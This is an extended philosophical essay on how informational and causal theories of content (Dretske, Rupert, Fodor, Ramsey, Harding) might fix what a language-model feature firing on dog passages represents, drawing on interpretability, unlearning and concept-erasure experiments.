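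Rupert could reply that the question is not a natural kind. He needs the restriction to natural kinds anyway, to exclude classes that are too narrow. Efficiency alone may be enough to exclude disjunctions, as the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article observe, because the triggering rate for a disjunction is an average of the rates for its parts, weighted by their frequency. "Dogs or wolves" has a rate of 960 in 1,200, or 80%, which is lower than the rate for dogs alone. But a narrow class can have a higher rate than the broader class that contains it. Suppose that D fires on all 800 of the dog passages that use the word "dog", and on 100 of the 200 that do not. "Passages about dogs that use the word" then has a rate of 100%, and without some restriction it would be chosen over "passages about dogs".

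Adams and Aizawa think the restriction helps little against the question, because questions, and even particular sentences, presumably belong to linguistic kinds. Rupert has some room to disagree. He counts as natural any kind that is theoretically interesting and useful to a successful non-intentional science, one that does without notions such as meaning, and linguistics is arguably not such a science.

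For a text-trained model, if this reply's restriction excludes either candidate, it excludes passages about dogs, the one it was supposed to protect. What a passage is about depends on its meaning, so passages about dogs are not a kind in any non-intentional science, whereas the question has a fixed spelling and can be identified without knowing what it means. A defender could relax the restriction and admit the topics that linguists and librarians use to sort texts. The theory would then explain the content of features through the content of texts, which falls short of Fodor's demand for an explanation in non-semantic terms, unless someone has already given one for the people who wrote the texts. Or the defender could count dogs themselves, which are a biological kind, as the cause of D, but dogs influence the model only through what people write.

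Rupert also has a clause for ambiguous terms, which Artiga and Sebastián quote. If two or more kinds have roughly equal success rates, and all other kinds have much lower rates, the term refers to all the kinds with the high rates. With rates of 100%, 90% and 30%, D might well refer to dogs or the question. Artiga and Sebastián reply that no such clause can distinguish an ambiguous concept from a consistent mistake, because both produce the same rates.

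### Precision, recall and base rates

Interpretability researchers compute the same quantities under other names. The precision of the label "dogs" is the share of D's firings that are on passages about dogs, here 82%. Its recall is the triggering rate, 90%. Dretske's definition in effect requires a precision of 100% and sets no minimum for recall. Rupert's rule selects by recall and sets no minimum for precision. A researcher who chose labels by recall alone would label D with the question, whose precision is below 5%.

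In practice researchers often use a score that reflects both. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model predict the activations of another model's neurons from their labels, and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If each label for D predicts only whether D fires, the correlation is 0.84 for "dogs", 0.20 for the question and 0.09 for "wolves". Averaged mutual information gives the same order. But "dogs, or the question" scores higher than any of them on both measures, with a correlation of 0.87 and 0.34 bits of mutual information. The longer label better predicts when D fires, but treating it as what D represents brings back the disjunction problem.

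A higher threshold for firing usually increases precision and lowers recall. Rupert discusses an argument by Peter Godfrey-Smith that an animal's best compromise between the two depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A predator of scarce prey can do well even if it attacks many lookalikes, as long as they are harmless. Rupert replies that this analysis assumes a state that leads automatically to one behaviour, and human thoughts rarely do that. D doesn't either, because its effect on the output depends on the rest of the passage. The reply defends the theory against Godfrey-Smith's argument, but it is not a reason to think that recall determines content.

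Most of these scores also depend on base rates, meaning how common each sort of passage is. If researchers tested D on equal numbers of passages about dogs and about everything else, and its firing rates stayed the same, its precision would rise from 82% to 98%. The effect on mutual information can be greater. In a collection with 50 passages about dogs and 1,000 that ask the question, again with the same firing rates, the mutual information would be about 0.39 bits for the question and 0.012 for dogs. D's content would change even though the network had stayed the same. A defender would have to specify which collection counts, and the training data are only one candidate.

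Artiga and Sebastián support this objection with the example of the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose that bees and droneflies each trigger a predator's state 60% of the time, and that 60% of the insects are droneflies. Droneflies then cause most occurrences of the state. Yet the predator avoids the insects, which makes sense only if the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous animal". They object that, on a statistical theory, killing some bees could change what an animal's state represents.

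The complaint holds against averaged mutual information and the share of firings. It is weaker against triggering rates, because killing bees does not change how reliably the remaining bees trigger the state. But triggering rates still depend on base rates within a category. If 500 in every 1,000 dog passages used the word "dog", instead of 800, D's triggering rate for dogs would fall from 90% to 75% without any change in the network.

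### The choice of candidates

Each rule's result also depends on which conditions we let it compare. The table covers dogs, wolves and riddles because somebody thought to include them. A condition such as "the passage is one of those on which D fires" is perfectly correlated with D and has about 0.50 bits of mutual information with it, the most that any condition could have. If that were D's content, D could never be wrong. Some restriction on the candidate conditions must therefore determine much of D's content, and the probabilities do not supply that restriction.

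Statistical theories have trouble excluding links in the causal chain that leads to a representation. Artiga and Sebastián note that a brain area thought to represent faces will usually correlate better with earlier stages of visual processing than with faces. In a network, the activations of the previous layer determine D's value completely, so under every statistical rule D would represent them rather than dogs. Chris Eliasmith, whose theory resembles Usher's, excludes anything that an internal computation connects to the state. Artiga and Sebastián object that one cannot identify the computations without already knowing what represents what. This objection is weaker for a network, because its layers are mathematical functions that one can write down without mentioning content. But Eliasmith's exclusion applies only inside the network, so it does not rule out the exact sequence of words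 in a passage, which also determines D's value completely.

### Representation by what can be recovered

One recent proposal removes the cause from the definition. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, begin with a readout procedure π, which takes a network's activations h and returns a signal s, such as a category or a reconstruction of the input. By definition,

h represents s if and only if π(h) = s.

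The activations h misrepresent an input if the readout procedure π returns a value, π(h), that differs from the input's true value. The definition also requires π to return the right answer for at least two inputs with different true values, which excludes trivial procedures such as one that always returns "dog". When someone sees a rope and reports a snake, the report is the readout, and the brain activity misrepresents the rope. Activity during a dream can represent a dog even though no dog caused it.

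If the readout is a probe that returns "dogs" whenever D is high, D misrepresents both the passages about wolves and the passage on tax law during which researchers switch it on by hand. The objections to Usher's second comparison do not apply here, because base rates do not affect these verdicts once the readout is fixed, and any number of states can represent the same thing.

The experiments by Onoo and colleagues offer some support for this last point. They added noise to a network's activations and searched for the input that best reproduced the noisy version. They measured the disturbance as 1 minus the correlation with the original activations. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they recovered images almost exactly after disturbances of up to 0.7. They also recovered text with high accuracy after similar disturbances to the lower layers of two language models, BERT and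 OPT-350m. Recovery from GPT-2 was much less accurate, though still well above chance. In the more successful cases, then, a wide region of activations yields the same input.

How informative this is about content depends on the procedure π. The experiments use one that recovers pixels or words, so the content of a language model's activations would be the text itself and not its topic. If π were instead a probe trained to return "dogs or wolves", D's errors on wolves would count as correct answers. The definition gives no reason to prefer either procedure. If a researcher chooses between them, the content derives from the researcher, as it does with a feature label.

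Onoo and colleagues motivate their definition by the failure of causal theories to explain misrepresentation. They cite Fodor's *Psychosemantics* for the view that activations represent whatever input produced them. That view leaves no room for error, but Fodor discussed it to replace it.

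## Asymmetric dependence and how it could be tested on features

Fodor's own theory ranks the causes of a state by which of them depend on which, regardless of how often each produces the state. On this view, D is about dogs if wolves activate it only because dogs do, while dogs would activate it whether or not wolves did. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, illustrates this kind of dependence with bicycles. Riding a bicycle depends on there being bicycles, but bicycles can exist without anyone riding them.

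### Fodor's conditions

Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists the conditions that Fodor gave in 1990. Applied to D, they imply that D means dogs if

1. it is a law that dogs cause D to fire,
2. dogs have actually caused some of its firings,
3. anything else that actually causes D to fire can do so only because of the law about dogs, and that law does not depend on the other causes, and
4. something other than dogs has actually caused some of its firings.

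In the rest of this section, "dogs" and "wolves" are short for passages about them. The laws can have exceptions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam explains in *A Theory of Reference* that Fodor had in mind generalisations like those of geology, which hold other things being equal. Fodor offered the conditions as sufficient for meaning, not necessary, so a state that fails them might still get its content in some other way.

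Fodor needed the fourth condition to avoid the conclusion that everything means something, since every effect carries information about its causes. He thought that a symbol, unlike an ordinary effect, keeps one meaning whatever causes it, and he called this the robustness of meaning. As a result, the condition does not guarantee content to a feature that fires only on dogs, which may seem odd.

The third condition solves the disjunction problem if passages about wolves activate D only because they resemble passages about dogs. D then means dogs, and its firing on wolves is an error. The question "Which animal barks?" also activates D only because passages about dogs do. The theory can therefore exclude the question from D's content without treating the firing as an error. The question's triggering rate of 100%, which made Rupert's rule fail, doesn't affect this result.

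This leaves "dogs or wolves" as a candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if the law about dogs failed, the law about dogs or wolves would fail too, because wolves depend on dogs. If the law about dogs or wolves failed, dogs might still activate D by themselves. The disjunction therefore depends on dogs, and not the reverse. (Fodor gave two other versions of this step, as the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article point out.)

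Fodor also requires the dependence to hold at a single time, so that breaking the basic law would immediately break the others. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because they had learned to associate it with food, which already made them salivate. That dependence came from past learning, and their salivation did not mean food.

### Breaking links in a network

Reliable counterfactuals connect dogs with feature D, although no law of nature does. For example, D would probably have fired if the passage had been about dogs. This kind of link can take the place of Fodor's law, and the rate at which passages about dogs trigger D measures its strength. Researchers can break the link by editing the model so that D fires on passages about dogs no more often than on unrelated passages.

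One way to do this is to remove connections between D and earlier parts of the network. Another is to erase a concept from an earlier layer's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein list LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, among the methods for doing this. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations, measured by squared distance, that reduces their covariance with the concept's label to 0. No linear classifier can then predict the concept better than a constant guess. A nonlinear computation might still recover it, so researchers would have to check that D had stopped firing on dogs.

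Goldstein and Levinstein use interventions to show that activations affect a model's output, which is another of Fodor's requirements for representation. Asymmetric dependence concerns what activates a feature, so testing it requires edits upstream of D.

Suppose D receives input from two earlier features. S responds to things that dogs and wolves have in common, such as paws, packs and howling. N responds to names for dogs, such as "dog", "puppy" and "spaniel". Either feature is enough to activate D. Passages about dogs usually activate both, while passages about wolves activate only S. If researchers cut the connection from S to D, wolves no longer activate D, but dogs still do through N. To stop dogs from activating D, researchers have to cut both connections, which also stops wolves from activating it. So the wolf link depends on the dog link, but not the reverse.

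A second network could have a third feature, W, which responds to the word "wolf" and also feeds into D. If researchers cut the connections from S and N, wolves still activate D through W, so in this network the wolf link does not depend on the dog link. D might fire on exactly the same passages in both networks, if every passage that activates W also activates S. Statistics about when D fires could not then distinguish the networks, but Fodor's theory does.

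The next table shows the possible results, with invented figures. Before any edit, D fires on 90% of passages about dogs and 30% of passages about wolves. Breaking either link reduces D's firing rate on the corresponding passages to about 1%.

| Rate for wolves after breaking the dog link | Rate for dogs after breaking the wolf link | Relation | Which of the two could D mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88% | wolves depend on dogs | dogs |
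| 29% | 88% | neither depends on the other | neither |
| 2% | 3% | each depends on the other | neither |
| 29% | 3% | dogs depend on wolves | wolves |

One can measure the dependence as the proportion of a rate that disappears. In the first row, the dependence of wolves on dogs is 1 − 2/30, or about 0.93, and the dependence of dogs on wolves is 1 − 88/90, or about 0.02.

Retraining a model without any passages about dogs would instead test whether D needed such passages to develop. Suppose wolves came to activate D during training only because D already responded to dogs, and further training then created a separate route from wolves to D. A retrained model might have no feature that fires on wolves, even though the wolf link in the existing model would survive the loss of the dog link. It would also be hard to decide which feature of the retrained model, if any, was D. Editing a fixed network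 avoids both problems. Unlearning, in which researchers fine-tune a model until it no longer shows some piece of knowledge, falls between retraining and editing. It starts from the existing model, but the extra training can create connections as well as weaken them.

### Which edits count

If researchers may add anything they like to a network, they can always break the dog link and keep the wolf link, for example by adding a component that detects dogs and suppresses D. Mariano reports that Ned Block made a similar objection to Fodor. Block argued that there is surely a possible world where "cow" means tree, so trees cause people to say "cow" and cows don't. Fodor replied that Block had made two changes, removing the link from cows and independently adding one from trees. Other things being equal, removing the cow link would not create the tree link. In a network, this reply amounts to allowing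 edits that remove connections and forbidding edits that add them.

Fodor also stated his condition in terms of possible worlds, in a passage that Boghossian quotes in *Naturalizing Content*. Some world in which only dogs cause D to fire must be nearer to the actual world than any in which something else causes D to fire and dogs don't. If distance is the number of connections removed, this version can give a different result from the table. Suppose that dogs reach D by ten connections and wolves by one separate connection. Removing the wolf connection leaves only dogs activating D, while it takes ten removals to leave only wolves. The network meets Fodor's condition even though the wolf link does not depend on the dog link. The test in the table is better because it distinguishes a dependent link from one that is merely weaker.

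But the table also presupposes a measure of distance between the original network and an edited one. There are usually many ways to stop dogs from activating D, and they may differ in whether wolves still activate it. The relevant edit is presumably the smallest, but the edit that changes the fewest connections may not be the one with the smallest total change in weights. Philosophers have the same difficulty in deciding which possible worlds are nearest.

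In another respect, networks make the theory clearer. Putnam complained that he could not judge what would happen if cats did not cause people to say "cat" unless somebody told him what situation to imagine. If that situation was one in which "cat" had a different reference, the theory would have assumed what it was supposed to explain. Researchers can specify an edit to a network without mentioning reference, then run the edited network and observe the result.

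### Objections to the theory

Researchers can cut every connection through which text reaches D and still activate D directly. Adams and Aizawa raised this problem for the brain in 1994. Microelectrodes could probably trigger almost any brain event, whether or not dogs or anything else could trigger it. They concluded that the third condition would rarely or never hold.

Like Rupert's rule, Fodor's conditions apply only to actual causes, so steering doesn't threaten D's content in a model that nobody has steered. This reply is unattractive because it implies that the conditions stopped guaranteeing the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature's content when Anthropic amplified it. A better reply is to count only causes that arrive through the model's input, as suggested earlier, because a network's input has a sharp boundary. This restriction still allows some unwanted causes. Researchers might search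 for a meaningless string of characters that activates D, and the string might still activate it after they had broken the link between dogs and D. A defender could say that laws don't concern a single contrived string, but the same method might produce thousands of them.

Indistinguishable causes present a different problem. Jadeite and nephrite are two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. If jadeite had stopped causing thoughts of jade, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa. Because the dependence is symmetric, the theory implies that such thoughts were about neither mineral. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it also implies that they were not about jade, since breaking the link with either mineral would have broken the link with jade. The equivalent for D is a news report about a real dog and a short story about an invented one in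 exactly the same words. Both produce the same activations everywhere in the model, so no edit can separate them.

Fodor's second condition was partly a response to this kind of case. Boghossian imagines a substance, ABC, that people could distinguish from water only by going somewhere they could not survive, such as the inside of a black hole. If ABC exists only on Pluto, it has never caused a thought of water, and the second condition excludes it. But if there were traces of ABC in local lakes, it would have caused some thoughts of water, and the theory could not exclude it, although Boghossian thinks "water" would still refer only to H₂O. The second condition doesn't help with D either, because news reports and short stories are both common.

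A defender could amend the theory to count inputs as a single cause if the network cannot distinguish them. D would then be about dogs, real or invented. Boghossian would object that we can mean one thing and not another without being able to tell them apart. He bases this on words such as "water", which names whatever kind of stuff most local samples belong to. There is less reason to think that D works like this, because nothing in the network seems to pick out a sample whose hidden nature then determines what D is about.

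The most serious objection may be that the dependence needs an explanation, and the obvious one relies on meaning. If a brain state is just a set of chemical events, it is puzzling that foxes could cause it only because dogs can. Saying that the state means dog and that people associate foxes with dogs would be circular, because it uses the meaning that the dependence was supposed to explain. The example with S and N gives a better answer for networks. There, the effect of wolves on D depends on the effect of dogs because every connection that carries the first also carries the second. This explanation doesn't refer to what D means, but it does refer to passages about dogs, so it still relies on the content of texts, as the relaxed version of Rupert's theory did.

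Putnam also doubts that the dependence is always asymmetric. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to use the word "soldier". If they didn't, it would probably be because the word's reference had changed, and then real soldiers wouldn't cause its use either. Passages about toy dogs may be a similar case. They activate D largely through the word "dog", so the smallest edit that stops them from activating D might disconnect it from the word, and many passages about real dogs would then stop activating D too. Researchers can measure how many would stop in a network, whereas we can only guess at the equivalent effect in people.

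Mariano points out that the theory must also determine which of a cause's many effects is the symbol for it, since horses cause people to think of cows as well as horses. Likewise, passages about dogs activate features for leashes, vets and English spelling. But one can apply the test to each feature separately. Passages about veterinary treatment for horses would presumably still activate the vet feature even if its link to dogs were broken, so that feature would not mean dogs. Several features might pass the test for dogs. Mariano considers such redundancy intolerable, but it is to be expected in a network whose layers pass on much of the same information.

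### The word "dog" as a rival

In explaining the theory, Putnam excludes cases in which someone says "cat" after seeing the letters C-A-T. We cannot exclude such cases for a text-trained model, because every ordinary cause of D's firing is a string of characters. If every other input activated D only by way of the word "dog", D would mean that word.

This may be the right conclusion for some features in a model's early layers. Such a feature might even fire on "dogma", if the model splits the word into "dog" and "ma". Mariano makes a similar point about the plant cowage, whose name contains the letters of "cow". The plant would still cause people to write those letters if cows did not.

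Fodor's best reply is that no particular stimulus is basic. A person may recognise a cow from a glimpse, a smell or a sound. With the right background beliefs, almost anything else could prompt the thought, including someone's testimony. Fodor argued that because one could never complete the list of such stimuli, there is no definite set of them for the thought to be about. Boghossian accepts this only for the sake of argument. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge both of Fodor's reasons for denying that thoughts are about sensory stimulation.

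For a language model, the list is finite. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible ten-token passages. Nobody could write out the ones that activate D, but they form a definite set, determined by the model's weights. Fodor would have to argue instead that such a miscellaneous set is not a property that could figure in a law.

Experiments can test the claim that no single stimulus is basic. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, which fires on text in several languages, also fires on images of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoder only on activations from text. The English name is therefore not the feature's only cause, but it might still be the basic one. A model could convert the French word "chien" into an internal equivalent of "dog" and activate D only through that equivalent. The French word's effect on D would then depend on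 the English word's effect.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the steps between words and shared features. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Language-specific features were active near the input and output, while between them all three languages shared features for smallness and for opposites. When they replaced the shared features for "small" with ones for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. These results suggest that each language has its own route to the shared features. To test Fodor's theory, researchers would also need to disconnect the English words from a shared feature and check whether the French and Chinese words still activate it.

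### Unlearning in one language

Some work on unlearning comes close to this intervention. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned models on new knowledge in one language, measured how far it became available in 173 other combinations of language and script, and then made the models unlearn it in the original language. In fewer than 20% of the other combinations, the knowledge became as inaccessible as it was in the original language. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) also found that unlearning mostly affected the language in which it took place, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French.

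*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning transfers better between languages that share a script or a family. This transfer is also asymmetric, depending on how well the model's original training covered each language. Performance differs between languages even before unlearning: in a single run, after fine-tuning in English, Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 97 on questions in English, 86 in German and 47 in Russian. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) suggests that the reason lies in the weights. Forgetting may spread where the model stores a fact in overlapping sets of parameters for two languages, and leave traces where the overlap is incomplete.

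If every other language had depended on the original one, blocking the original should have blocked the others too. The results therefore count against the idea that the knowledge tested depends on a single basic language. They are weaker evidence about features, because the researchers measured answers to questions rather than what activates a given feature. Fine-tuning may also have taught the models to withhold an answer in one language while leaving the underlying link intact.

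Suppose D does have separate routes from English words, French words and images. The English word "dog" would then not be its basic cause, but dogs might not be either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the corresponding case for the senses and concludes that there may be no basic law.

The result depends on whether the link between a class of inputs and D breaks only when every route is lost, or when any one route is lost. If every route must be lost, the dog link survives when French words stop activating D, as Fodor would want. But the link with "dogs or wolves" also survives for as long as dogs activate D. Since wolves activate D only if dogs do, the dog link and the disjunctive link break together, so the disjunction is as basic as dogs. If losing one route is enough, the disjunctive link breaks as soon as wolves stop activating D, so dogs are more basic. But then the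 dog link also breaks as soon as French words stop activating D, even though English words still activate it.

Fodor seems to need the first standard for dogs and the second for "dogs or wolves". He could defend this by arguing that being a dog is a single property and being a dog or a wolf is not. That defence is close to Rupert's restriction to natural kinds, and relying on it means that asymmetric dependence alone does not solve the disjunction problem.

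### Erasing concepts from image generators

Researchers have made comparisons like those in the table using text-to-image models. They edit a model to stop it producing a certain object or style, usually something objectionable, and then measure the effect on other concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes experiments that erased concepts one at a time, beginning with the English Springer, a breed of dog, and used a classifier's confidence to measure how well the edited model could still produce each of the others. The effects were mostly limited to related concepts, with two unexplained exceptions, "Bell Cote" and "Oboe". They were also asymmetric, in that erasing one concept could affect a second less than erasing the second affected the first.

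*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) gives figures for one such erasure. Researchers removed "cat" from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and another model tried to recognise the images it then produced. With one erasure method, the recognition rates changed as follows:

| Requested image | Before erasing "cat" | After |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 100% | 14% |
| kitten | 100% | 29% |
| British Shorthair | 90% | 47% |
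| panther | 84% | 42% |
| lynx | 94% | 75% |
| tiger | 100% | 94% |
| house | 100% | 100% |

Panthers lost half their rate and tigers almost none, which is hard to explain by their similarity to cats alone. Testing whether panthers depend asymmetrically on cats would also require erasing "panther" and seeing what happened to cats. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "cup" reduced accuracy for "wine glass" from over 90% to under 50%, but showing asymmetric dependence would again require the reverse test, erasing "wine glass" and measuring the effect on "cup". *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) found that removing "garbage truck" made the model worse at generating boats, cars and buses but had little effect on unrelated concepts.

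How much erasing one concept affects others also depends on the method. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that destroy a model's ability to produce something from methods that guide the model away from it. The first kind tends to affect related concepts more. Testing Fodor's theory requires the first kind, because guiding a model away from a concept leaves the link in place. The same paper considers whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's, but not the reverse, and concludes that current methods do not allow that much control.

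These experiments start from a word and measure what a model can draw, whereas a test of D would measure which passages activate a feature. An asymmetry in what the model can draw does not imply an asymmetry in what activates the feature, but the experiments show that researchers can compare erasures in both directions for many pairs of concepts.

### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested asymmetric dependence on a feature. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested another part of Fodor's work, his theory of concepts. The networks met many of the theory's predictions, but the researchers did not find a causal connection between the representations of complex concepts and those of their parts.

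A direct test could use existing methods:

1. Collect passages about dogs in several languages, with and without the word for "dog", together with passages about wolves, riddles about dogs and unrelated passages. Keep half of each group for the final measurements.
2. On the other half, trace which connections upstream of D carry the effect of each group.
3. Find the smallest set of removals that reduces D's rate for dogs to its rate for unrelated passages. Among sets of about the same size, choose the one that least affects wolves.
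4. Do the same in the other direction, and then for the word "dog", each language and the riddles.
5. Measure every group's rate on the passages kept back, and repeat the test with a different measure of an edit's size.

The third step is needed because disabling D would stop both dogs and wolves from activating it, which would look like dependence. Researchers should conclude that D's response to wolves depends on its response to dogs only if they have looked for an edit of similar size that removes the response to dogs but keeps the response to wolves, and found none. They should also check that features for other animals still work, since general damage to the model could produce the same result.

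If D's responses to wolves, riddles and individual words all depended on its response to dogs, and its response to dogs depended on none of them, D would be a good candidate for meaning dogs. Boghossian argues that Fodor's theory also requires a situation in which only the basic cause operates, so researchers could look for an edit after which D fires only on dogs. If D's response to wolves didn't depend on its response to dogs, Fodor's conditions would not make D mean dogs, however often dogs triggered it. If all the other responses depended on the response to the English word "dog", D would mean the word. If the result changed with how researchers measured the size of an edit, the theory would not determine D's content until somebody justified choosing one measure.

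Even the most favourable result would not settle whether D is about dogs or about passages on dogs. Breaking the link between dogs and D while keeping the link between passages and D would require changing what people write, which no edit to the network does. Dogs can activate D only through passages, but passages about dogs would still activate D if no dog had influenced them. Fodor's conditions therefore seem to make D's link to the passages more basic than its link to dogs.

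## Why covariation may not be enough

Even if every other cause of D's firing turned out to depend on dogs, someone could deny that D represents dogs by denying that it represents anything. Lightning reliably causes thunder, but we rarely conclude that thunder represents lightning. The theories so far mostly address which condition a representation is about. The philosopher William Ramsey thinks that philosophers have neglected the question of what makes a state a representation in the first place.

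### Ramsey's challenge

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, argues that anyone who posits representations inside a system has to explain how a physical state functions as a representation there. He calls this the job description challenge. According to Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey requires the state to have content that does not derive from an interpreter, to interact causally with other states, and to have content that helps explain how the system works. His argument relies mostly on the last requirement.

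A receptor is a state that some condition reliably triggers, whether or not the state represents anything. Ramsey argues that most of the "representations" in neuroscience and in connectionism (the study of neural networks as models of the mind) are only receptors. In his chapter on receptors, he discusses NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. Its hidden units, the ones between input and output, responded differently to letters for vowels than to letters for consonants. Ramsey can accept this finding and still deny that the units represent vowels. On his view they are relay circuits, because they respond to certain inputs and influence later processing.

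Ramsey compares receptors to the firing pin of a gun. Pulling the trigger reliably moves the pin, the pin discharges the round, and the manufacturer put it there to do this. Being told that the pin represents the pulling of the trigger doesn't help anyone understand guns better. Similarly, once we know that passages about dogs make D fire, and that D's firing makes the word "bark" more probable, it is hard to see what we learn by also saying that D represents dogs.

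Ramsey first made this case against connectionism in a 1997 paper, *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* The philosopher William Bechtel objected that the argument, if it worked, would also count against a much wider range of theories. Ramsey accepted that implication and developed it in the book.

Ramsey does accept some kinds of representation. He compares two imaginary cars that have to follow an S-shaped track without a driver. In one car, contact with a wall pushes in a rod, which turns the steering wheel away from the wall. This rod is a receptor. In the other, a rudder moves along a groove with the same shape as the track, and the front wheels copy the rudder's orientation. The groove is a model of the track, and the car stays on course because the groove stands in for the track. Ramsey thinks that traditional computer programs often contain such models, and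 that neural networks mostly contain receptors.

### Recruitment and success

Dretske had already offered an answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings plays no part in breaking it. For content to matter, the fact that a state indicates something must help explain what the state does. Dretske proposed that this happens when a system recruits an indicator, so that the state comes to cause certain behaviour because of what it indicates. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature, and engineers connected it to the furnace for that reason. In animals, learning connects internal indicators to behaviour.

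Training makes similar connections in a network. Suppose that D affects the score for the word "bark" through a single weight w. Let d be D's value, p the probability the model assigns to "bark" as the next word, and y either 1 or 0, depending on whether "bark" comes next. With the usual measure of error, one step of training changes the weight by

Δw = η(y − p)d,

where η is a small positive number. Averaged over many passages, w grows if D tends to be high when "bark" occurs more often than the model predicts. D therefore has its effect on "bark" because of a correlation, as Dretske's theory requires.

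Ramsey replies that the firing pin also meets Dretske's conditions, since the pin is in the gun because it reliably responds to the trigger. Sprevak agrees that this is a powerful challenge. One could answer that a gunsmith chooses a pin for its hardness and momentum, whereas the formula uses only D's value. Any other variable with the same values would have acquired the same weight, so D looks more like a carrier of information than the pin does. But Ramsey's main complaint still stands, because the correlation provides the whole explanation and calling it content adds nothing.

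The formula also leaves open which correlation matters. It mentions the next word, not dogs. D correlates with "bark" because passages about dogs tend to continue in certain ways, but it also correlates with the condition "dogs or wolves" and with the word "dog". Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* allows a state to carry information about all of these, but holds that the state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition directly explains how the system succeeds at a task that evolution or learning has shaped it to perform.

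Suppose D makes "leash", "breeder" and "vet" more probable. These predictions are often right in passages about dogs and mostly wrong in passages about wolves, so D's correlation with dogs, not its correlation with wolves, explains why its effects reduce the model's errors. If D instead promoted "paw", "howl" and "pack", its correlation with "dogs or wolves" would explain the success at least as well. Shea's account can therefore distinguish between candidate contents that covariation alone could not. On this account, content also explains why the network's processing succeeds, in addition to what the processing is.

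Sprevak answers Ramsey along similar lines. Ramsey allows models to count as representations because they explain how an agent acts successfully. But neuroscientists also use receptors to explain successful action. An edge detector in the visual system belongs to a larger model of the scene, and its activity stands in for the edge in later processing. Sprevak also points out that Ramsey attacks the receptor notion only as an account of what makes something a representation. Covariation might still determine the content of states that qualify as representations for other reasons, which would leave much of Dretske's and Fodor's work intact.

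*The explanatory need for mental representations in cognitive science* (2003) replies to Ramsey's earlier paper by distinguishing a possible explanation from the true one. One can always imagine an explanation of a network's behaviour that mentions no representations, just as one can for a traditional program, but the true explanation may still mention them. One has to investigate the system to find out, because the form of the explanation doesn't settle the question.

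In *Structural and Indicator Representations* (2021), Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro argued that the difference between rods and grooves is one of degree. A thermostat's strip has many possible positions, and their order matches the order of the temperatures, so the strip is a receptor that also shares structure with what it tracks. A feature that is only ever on or off has hardly any structure to share, but the activations from which Gurnee and Tegmark recovered the latitude and longitude of places have a good deal. It seems arbitrary to call each coordinate a receptor and deny that the pair amounts to a crude map.

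Artiga accepts a lower standard, arguing that detectors are genuine representations even in plants and insects. These include the state that makes a carnivorous plant close its leaves on a spider and the one that draws a mosquito towards the lactic acid in human sweat. D easily meets this standard. Ward (2026) is stricter, holding that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can be separated from any particular behaviour. D arguably meets this condition too, since its effect depends on the rest of the passage. A firing pin does only one thing, but the same firing of D could favour "bark" in an English story and "aboie" in a French one.

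### Harding's three criteria

The word "use" covers several things in this debate. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. A rat's brain might hold details of a maze's wall texture in a usable format, even though they don't help the rat find the cheese. A state could also carry useful information in a usable format without affecting behaviour.

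In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turned such distinctions into tests for language models. On Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

The test for information is a successful probe. Let Z be the property, h the activations and L the probe's average error in bits on new examples. L can never be lower than the uncertainty about Z that remains given h, so

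I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

If half of the test passages are about dogs, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe has an average error of 0.2 bits on these passages, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the topic.

To test for use, researchers intervene on the activations to remove the information about Z, leave everything else alone, and check whether the output gets worse. Defining this removal is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers extract the information. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention removes information about Z if it makes every plausible probe less certain about Z. If a probe's confidence in a yes-or-no prediction about dogs drops from 95% to 60%, for example, its uncertainty rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits. A probe is plausible only if it resembles what the later layers could compute, so if those layers were linear, only linear probes would count.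 Nobody can check every plausible probe, but researchers can train several and treat them as a sample.

It is just as hard to edit one property without changing others. Harding considers the language model BERT choosing between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ... at us". An edit that removes the information about which nouns are singular might also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence's grammar. BERT would then lose its preference for "waves", and researchers would wrongly conclude that the preference had depended on the information about number. Harding therefore requires that probes for all other properties give roughly the same predictions before and after the edit.

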